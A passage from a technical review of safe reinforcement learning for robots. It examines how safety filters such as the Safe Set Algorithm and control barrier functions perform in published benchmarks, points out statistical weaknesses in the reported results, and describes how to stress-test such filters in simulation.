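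It is also unclear why demonstrations help. They replace the proposed control with the executed one in the training data, and the fixed ratio can make corrected steps more frequent in training than in the run. The experiment doesn't include a learner with a single buffer of executed controls, which would have separated these effects. Chen and Liu found the penalty variant slightly worse than the plain monitor and concluded that safe control is too hard to learn from a penalty. They tried only one penalty weight, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

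They also compared the monitor with other methods for safe learning:

| Method | Success | Failure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 7.4% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic shields | 13.8% | 80.4% | 5.8% |
| Linear control barrier function | 74.6% | 21.8% | 3.6% |
| Barrier function with the safety index | 52.8% | 45.4% | 1.8% |
| Safe Set Algorithm, plain | 50.2% | 49% | 0.8% |

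Constrained policy optimisation had by far the most collisions because it learns its constraint by violating it. Fifty episodes are very few for such a method. In Oh and colleagues' tests, it needed far more steps than the other learners but matched most of them after longer training. The comparison therefore shows that the method is dangerous early in training, but not how safe its final policy would be.

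Probabilistic shields block controls whose estimated risk is too high. They were developed for problems with a finite number of states and controls, and here they left the vehicle little freedom to move.

The linear barrier function reached the goal more often than the plain Safe Set Algorithm (74.6 against 50.2 percent), but it also collided more often (3.6 against 0.8 percent). Chen and Liu say that a linear function is too simple to judge safety in this environment. It may have let the vehicle through gaps that the safety index ruled out, some of them dangerous. When the barrier function used the Safe Set Algorithm's index, the two methods had nearly the same success rate, so much of the difference between them seems to come from the index. The Safe Set Algorithm with demonstrations had the highest success rate in this table, but Chen and Liu did not give the other methods demonstrations.

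### How much the numbers support

Over 500 episodes per learner, the Safe Set Algorithm had 4 collisions and the barrier function with the same index had 9. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27 percent of the time. The linear barrier function had 18, and a split that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time if it were as safe as the Safe Set Algorithm. Both calculations treat episodes as independent, although episodes from the same training run share a policy. The monitored learners had between 4 and 7 collisions each, and these differences are too small to rank them by safety.

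Some of the collision rates don't fit this number of episodes. TD3's 31.7 percent would mean 158.5 collisions, and the rates for the novelty bonus without a monitor and parameter noise with a monitor would also include half a collision. Chen and Liu don't explain how they obtained these rates.

The percentages in the row for the novelty bonus without a monitor add up to 102.5. The paper's average rewards help locate the mistake, because almost all of them match a payoff of 2,000 for reaching the goal and −500 for a collision. For TD3 alone, 2 percent of 2,000 minus 31.7 percent of 500 is −118.5, and the paper reports −118.6. The novelty bonus earned −133.8, which implies a collision rate of about 47.6 percent, so the reported 47.8 is roughly right and the failure figure of 49.5 is probably too high. By the same calculation, the average reward for probabilistic shields should be 247, not the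 reported 287.

With these payoffs, the threshold is strict, because an average of 1,900 over 20 episodes requires at least 19 successes and no collision. Chen and Liu considered 50 episodes long enough for the monitored learners to converge, but the plain learner took 254 on average to reach the threshold. Its 50.2 percent success rate therefore describes early training and may understate what it can eventually achieve.

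The average of 254 episodes may be misleading. If two of the ten runs never reached the threshold, they would contribute 200 of the 254 episodes and about 200,000 of the 240,000 steps. The reduction to 8,464 steps would then come mainly from learners with demonstrations not getting stuck, rather than from every learner becoming 28 times faster. Chen and Liu say that the version with demonstrations learned the task in every run, but they don't report how many runs of the plain version failed.

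The learner with the novelty bonus raises another doubt. A run that reaches the threshold within 23 episodes can have had at most about 4 unsuccessful episodes by then, but this learner had about 14 in the 50-episode runs. Either its policy often got worse after reaching the threshold, or its results vary widely between runs.

Chen and Liu list among their contributions a proof that the framework guarantees safety with high probability, except where no safe control exists. The paper contains no such proof and derives no probability. Chen and Liu attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles surrounding the vehicle. Since the monitor doesn't account for the obstacles' accelerations, some collisions may have occurred even though a safe control existed.

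### Removing the monitor after training

A trained policy that no longer needed its monitor would save computing time and would not depend on precise distance measurements during operation. Chen and Liu report no test of their policies without the monitor. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, carried out such a test with a control barrier function as the monitor. A simulated robot with velocity control had to cross a square area with obstacles and reach a goal. They trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

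| Training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Monitor and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the monitor did worse when the monitor was removed than a policy trained with neither a monitor nor a safety penalty. This happened because of action aliasing. While the monitor corrected the learner's proposals, a proposal that led straight into an obstacle had no bad consequences for the learner, so training did not discourage such proposals. The policy trained without either at least experienced its collisions.

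The penalty made removal possible. It is the sum of the amount by which a proposal misses the safety constraint and a term, at most 1, that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed controls. With the Safe Set Algorithm's constraint, the proposal in the running example would miss the required rate by 3.567 and lie 1.783 from the executed control, so the penalty would be almost 4.57. Yang and colleagues multiply the penalty by 100, whereas reaching the goal earns a reward of only 1, in addition to the rewards for progress towards it.

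When tested without a monitor, the policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as the one trained with both the penalty and the monitor, at 91.9 against 92.7 percent. Over 1,000 layouts, a difference that small could be due to chance. The gap widened to 87.6 against 91.7 percent when normally distributed disturbances with a standard deviation of a fifth of the top speed acted on the robot in training and testing. The monitor's main benefit in this experiment was preventing violations while the robot was learning.

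Even the best policy failed more often without the monitor, in 73 of the 1,000 layouts compared with 10 with it. Yang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with steps up to 0.3 metres high without a monitor. These trials show that the approach can work on a real robot, but the paper gives no failure rate for them.

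More recent work keeps the monitor after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the policy learns to work with that filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains its policy through a learned filter, with no safety term in the reward, and also deploys the policy and filter together. Its proof that this does not reduce performance holds for a perfect filter, and the paper notes that the learned filter only approximates one. A policy trained this way resembles the monitor-only policy in Yang and colleagues' test, so it is a poor candidate for running without the monitor.

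Fewer corrections during training are not enough to justify removing the monitor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter changed the steering plans of a simulated drifting vehicle heavily at first and much less later. But this decline was measured only in states the vehicle visited while the filter was protecting it. Without the filter, one bad control input can take the vehicle to states that never occurred in training. A fairer test runs the policy in simulation without corrections, while the monitor records what it would have changed.

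## Testing the monitor and comparing it with other methods

The guarantees hold if the robot behaves as its model predicts, starts in the right set and always has a safe control when the monitor needs one. An engineer can test all of this in simulation. The point robot is again the example, with an acceleration limit of 1.5 metres per second squared, a top speed of 1.2 metres per second and the index φ = 1 − d − k·ḋ. With k = 1.13, the motors can just make φ fall by η = 0.5 per second in the hardest state.

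### Checking the index on a grid

Before any run, a program computes the lowest φ̇ that the motors can produce at each state in a grid of states with φ ≥ 0. For the point robot this is L_fφ − 1.5k. If each motor has its own limit, the program sets each control to whichever limit lowers φ̇, so it doesn't need a solver.

The program should store the lowest φ̇ for each state, not just whether the state passed. When the robot approaches head-on at top speed, this value is −0.5 for k = 1.13, −0.3 for k = 1 and +0.15 for k = 0.7. With k = 1, the index can still fall, so lowering η to 0.3 is enough. With k = 0.7, the index rises whatever the robot does, so the designer needs a new k.

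States without a safe control can lie between grid points, so the check should search for them locally, starting from the worst states on the grid. For crowded scenes, it must also include states where two obstacles have a positive safety index, and a solver must look for one control that satisfies both constraints. These states are sampled randomly because a grid would have too many combinations.

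### Runs with a hostile reference control

A trained policy may rarely come close to an obstacle, in which case its runs hardly test the monitor. A better test replaces the policy with a program that always proposes full acceleration towards the nearest obstacle. A second program can steer towards the gap between two obstacles, where the constraints are most likely to conflict.

The first group of runs starts from safe states, with both φ and φ0 at or below zero. In theory φ then stays at or below zero, but in practice it can become positive because the monitor checks it only once per time step. Suppose the point robot is approaching an obstacle at 1 metre per second and φ is just below zero when the monitor checks it. If the hostile program then accelerates towards the obstacle, φ reaches 0.28 by the next check, 0.1 seconds later. Halving the time step to 0.05 seconds halves that value to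 0.14.

Zhao and colleagues show the effect of step length with a simulated robot that drives forward and turns. They computed its controls as if time were continuous but applied each one for 0.01 seconds. The index jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. When they instead required the index to be lower at the end of each step, it fell steadily to below zero.

The second group of runs starts from unsafe states and measures recovery. At 1.5 metres and top speed, the point robot's index is 0.86, so it should reach zero within 1.72 seconds. The index does reach zero in that time, even with the hostile program, but the robot comes within 0.83 metres of the obstacle first. Full braking would have stopped it at 1.02 metres. This run would look like a success from the index alone, so the smallest distance belongs in the log too.

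The engineer then repeats both groups with deliberate errors, such as motors that deliver less than the monitor commands. The point robot's index should keep falling as long as the motors deliver more than about 71 percent of the commanded amount, so a monitor that fails at 90 percent also has some other fault.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026, preprint) simulates sensor errors by changing the distances just before the safety filter reads them. The physical simulation is left alone, so the log still contains the true distances. The paper uses these to find the smallest distance between any part of the robot and any obstacle at each step, and counts the steps at which it is negative.

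Besides the smallest distance and φ, the log should contain the size of every correction and every solver failure. Some of Ghosh and colleagues' runs printed "No Solution" repeatedly, but they did not count how often, so it is unclear how many of the collisions followed a solver failure. The most useful patterns are these:

| Pattern in the log | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The solver fails with one obstacle nearby | The constants k, n or η don't suit the motors |
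| The solver fails only with several obstacles nearby | The constraints conflict |
| φ rises above zero after a safe start, and a shorter step reduces the excess | The time step is too long |
| φ rises above zero after a safe start, whatever the step | The model, a sensor or the assumed obstacle motion is wrong |
| φ takes longer than φ(0)/η to reach zero | The motors are at their limits, or the programme uses a proportional rate |
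| φ is negative but the robot is too close | The start was outside the safe set, or the index has no margin σ |
| Corrections are large and frequent, without collisions | The learner relies on the monitor, or the index is too cautious |
| No corrections at all | The run did not test the monitor, or the monitor did not detect the obstacle |

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot collides with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent. The chance of no collision in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

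(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

If no collisions occur in N episodes, the 95 percent upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 0.6 percent after 500 collision-free episodes but 14 percent after 20, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The bound is higher if there are any collisions. The Safe Set Algorithm had four in Chen and Liu's 500 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent.

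The bound is weaker when episodes share a learner, as they did within each of Chen and Liu's ten training runs. If a fault appears in only some runs, ten runs without a fault rule out only one that affects more than about 26 percent of runs.

A test can also cover less than its number of episodes suggests. If the monitor corrected a control in only 50 of 500 clean episodes, the other 450 don't test its corrections. The bound for episodes in which it has to act is then about 6 percent.

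The bound applies only under the test conditions. If the learner later changes its policy, the robot may enter states that were rare in the test. Runs with an adversarial reference control don't estimate the collision rate in normal operation, but they reveal faults in far fewer episodes.

### The Safety Gym evaluation

Zhao and colleagues tested the implicit safe set algorithm, the version that finds safe controls by trying them in a simulator, on a small wheeled robot in Safety Gym. The robot drives to a target in the goal task and pushes a box to a target in the push task. Each setting contains one or four obstacles with a radius of 0.05 or 0.15. The obstacles are either hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot is penalized for entering, or solid pillars.

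The learner was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm without safety constraints. Zhao and colleagues compared the monitored learner with plain PPO and three safe learning methods. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for safety costs and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected cost at each update. A learned safety layer uses recorded data to fit a linear model of how controls affect the cost, then uses the model to correct each control. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero.

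The monitored learner had zero cost in all eight settings, both during training and at the end of it. The table gives the final reward and the other methods' average cost over the whole of training, each divided by plain PPO's value and averaged over five random seeds:

| Setting | Reward, monitor | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward, CPO | Reward, safety layer | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost, CPO | Cost, safety layer |
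|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.038 | 0.859 | 0.944 | 1.110 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 1.022 | 1.014 | 0.797 | 0.676 | 0.963 |
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 1.008 | 1.086 | 1.011 | 1.018 | 0.760 | 0.398 | 1.048 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.895 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 1.038 | 0.645 | 0.303 | 1.063 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 | 1.056 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 1.017 | 0.239 | 0.494 | 1.063 |
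| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 | 0.965 | 1.035 | 1.060 | 1.094 | 0.159 | 0.221 | 0.780 |
| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 0.841 | 1.124 | 0.872 | 1.107 | 0.384 | 0.228 | 0.610 |
| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.748 | 0.385 | 1.212 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the monitored learner earned 95 percent ± 9 percent of the reward of the three safe learning methods. This result can be reproduced from the table by dividing the monitored learner's reward by that of each of the three methods in every setting. If it was calculated this way, the 9 percent is the spread of the 24 ratios, which range from 75 to 109 percent, and not a margin of error for the average.

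Compared with plain PPO, the monitor reduced reward little or not at all when the learner had to avoid one hazard or pillar on the way to a goal. Reward fell most in the push task with four hazards, to 0.727. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO lost about as much reward in that task and still had safety violations.

### Why the other methods kept violating

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO estimate a policy's cost from episodes the robot has already run, so they can learn about hazards only if the robot enters some during training. As the policy improves, violations become rarer and the learner gets less information about the remaining hazards. With a single hazard of radius 0.05, violations were so rare that PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reduced the training cost by only 14 and 6 percent, respectively. In the same setting, PPO-Lagrangian's cost per episode at the end of training was 59 percent higher than plain PPO's.

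The learned safety layer checks every control in advance, but its cost during training was higher than plain PPO's in five of the eight settings. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear model, which is inaccurate for the simulator's strongly nonlinear physics, and to the possibility that no suitable control exists for lowering the cost. The hazard cost depends only on distance, like the safety specification that cannot serve as a safety index for a robot controlled through acceleration. The layer's costs during training and at the end of it are the same in the setting with four large hazards as in the setting with one pillar, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

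Unlike the other methods, the monitor can try out controls in the same simulator that runs the task and then reset the state, so its model has no error. In the journal version, published in December 2025, Zhao and colleagues say they do not analyse the black-box model's accuracy. The tests also used at most four obstacles, none of which moved. The zeros are therefore good evidence that the method works with an exact model in sparse scenes, but a real robot would also need tests with model errors.

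### The legged robot and the recovery test

Another experiment used Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 controls and 80 state variables, in the goal task with one hazard of radius 0.15. The monitored learner again had no violations over five seeds, and it earned the highest reward of all the methods. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned much less than plain PPO, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning to walk under a constraint. The search for safe controls can therefore work in 12 dimensions, although avoiding a single hazard is an easy test.

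The main runs used η = 0, so they did not test recovery. For the recovery test, Zhao and colleagues added a rule that stops the robot from circling an obstacle at a constant distance. They started the monitored robot and a plain PPO robot from the same unsafe states in 20 trials. The monitored robot returned to the safe set within 100 time steps in every trial, while the PPO robot's cost fluctuated without settling. With only 20 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

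### SPARK and its stress test

The humanoid toolkit SPARK is a harder test because many parts of the robot can collide at once. Sun and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare five filters on a simulated Unitree G1. The robot had to reach its goals without a collision within 200 steps, either with its whole body or with its arms while the base stayed fixed. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | Safe Set Algorithm | Sublevel safe set | Control barrier function | Sliding mode | Potential field |
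|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, 10 fixed obstacles | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 95.0 |
| Whole body, 50 fixed obstacles | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Whole body, 10 moving obstacles | 98.3 | 100 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Whole body, 50 moving obstacles | 78.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Arms only, 10 fixed obstacles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Arms only, 50 fixed obstacles | 86.7 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 41.7 |
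| Arms only, 10 moving obstacles | 88.3 | 90.0 | 55.0 | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| Arms only, 50 moving obstacles | 81.7 | 80.0 | 48.3 | 95.0 | 41.7 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the sublevel version of the Safe Set Algorithm succeeded in 92 percent of runs and the original in 90 percent. Sliding mode did badly when the whole body moved among 50 obstacles, but it matched or beat every other filter in the arm tasks. The control barrier function fell furthest behind the Safe Set Algorithm in the arm tasks with moving obstacles. Its extra constraints near harmless obstacles probably matter more when the base is fixed and the robot has fewer ways around them, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

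Sun and colleagues report using 50 settings per task, but all their rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which fits 60 runs. If there were 60, a rate of 100 percent is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 4.9 percent, and the difference between 78.3 and 85 percent is only four runs.

SPARK also gives each step a safety score, which is 1 without a violation, about 0.6 for a violation of 1 centimetre and 0.14 for 2 centimetres. With ten moving obstacles and a fixed base, the Safe Set Algorithm averaged 0.345, so the robot must have been too close to something in at least 65 percent of steps. Some of these violations may have been unavoidable, since a fixed robot can't move away from an obstacle that drifts into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not separate such cases from failures of the method. SPARK assumes that the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly,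 so it doesn't test whether an index leaves enough room for braking.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a related SPARK task with stationary obstacles and varied their number. They counted the time steps in which the robot was in collision:

| Method | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Set Algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
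| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

With five obstacles, the Safe Set Algorithm was the only method that had collisions. The sublevel version acts in the same states and differs only in the required rate, so a badly chosen η may have caused the collisions, but the paper doesn't test this. Three methods had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that where the obstacles were placed mattered as much as how many there were. One long contact also adds many steps to the count, so the count is a poor measure of how often the robot hit something.

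The ranking changed again when Ghosh and colleagues corrupted the sensor data. Random errors in the distances hurt the potential field most, while the Safe Set Algorithm stayed comparatively safe. When the obstacle data was ten steps old, the longest delay tested, the Safe Set Algorithm had the most collision steps and the potential field had the fewest. Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary. Full runs took several hours per seed, so they tested only one task with few repetitions.

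### Reachability, predictive filters and constrained learning

SPARK compares filters that all react to the present value of an index. Three other approaches differ more fundamentally in what they have to know and when they do the work:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Set Algorithm | Control-affine equations and a valid index | Every step, if a safe control exists | Early intervention, and conflicts in crowds |
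| Implicit safe set algorithm | A simulator or learned model, and a valid index | Every step, if the model is exact | Many simulated controls per step |
| Reachability filter | Equations and bounds on disturbances | Every step, from every state that can be kept safe | Offline computation that grows exponentially |
| Predictive filter | A model and a set of safe final states | Every step, once it has a first safe plan | A whole plan to optimise at every step |
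| Constrained policy optimisation | A cost signal | Average cost, approximately | Violations during training |

A *reachability filter* computes offline, for every state, whether any sequence of controls can keep the robot safe against the worst disturbance. It can therefore wait until the last possible moment to intervene. If the point robot approaches head-on at top speed, the filter intervenes at 1.48 metres, whereas the monitor with the safety index used in the tests above starts intervening at 2.36 metres. But the usual method stores the results on a grid, which would need 10⁸⁰ entries to cover ten values for each of Doggo's 80 state variables. For a robot with few state variables and a reliable model, a reachability filter is usually the better choice, because it doesn't need a hand-designed index.

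At every step, a *predictive filter* looks for a short sequence of controls that begins as close as possible to the learner's control and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still. If it finds no such plan, the robot follows the rest of the previous plan. With an exact model and predictable obstacles, the previous plan is still safe, so one safe plan at the start is enough for the guarantee.

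Planning ahead would have saved the point robot trapped between two approaching obstacles, because a plan of one or two seconds includes the delayed effect of accelerating upwards. But the planner has to solve a larger problem. The point robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop from top speed, so with steps of 0.05 seconds a plan has at least 16 steps and 32 unknown controls, compared with two for the Safe Set Algorithm. The planner also has to search the non-convex space around the obstacles, so it may miss a safe route.

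The implicit safe set algorithm can be slow too. Zhao and colleagues' monitor looks for safe controls along several directions from the learner's proposal. This search took an average of 0.076 seconds per correction for the wheeled robot and 0.46 seconds for Doggo when it tried the directions one at a time. Simulation took 98 percent of the computing time in the wheeled robot's tests. Parallel computing or a faster model would help, but if the faster model is learned, it would bring back the prediction errors that the Safety Gym tests avoided.

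Constrained policy optimisation needs no model and adds no computation while the robot runs. It suits tasks where training happens in simulation and occasional violations afterwards are acceptable. An engineer can also add a monitor to check each control that a policy trained this way outputs.
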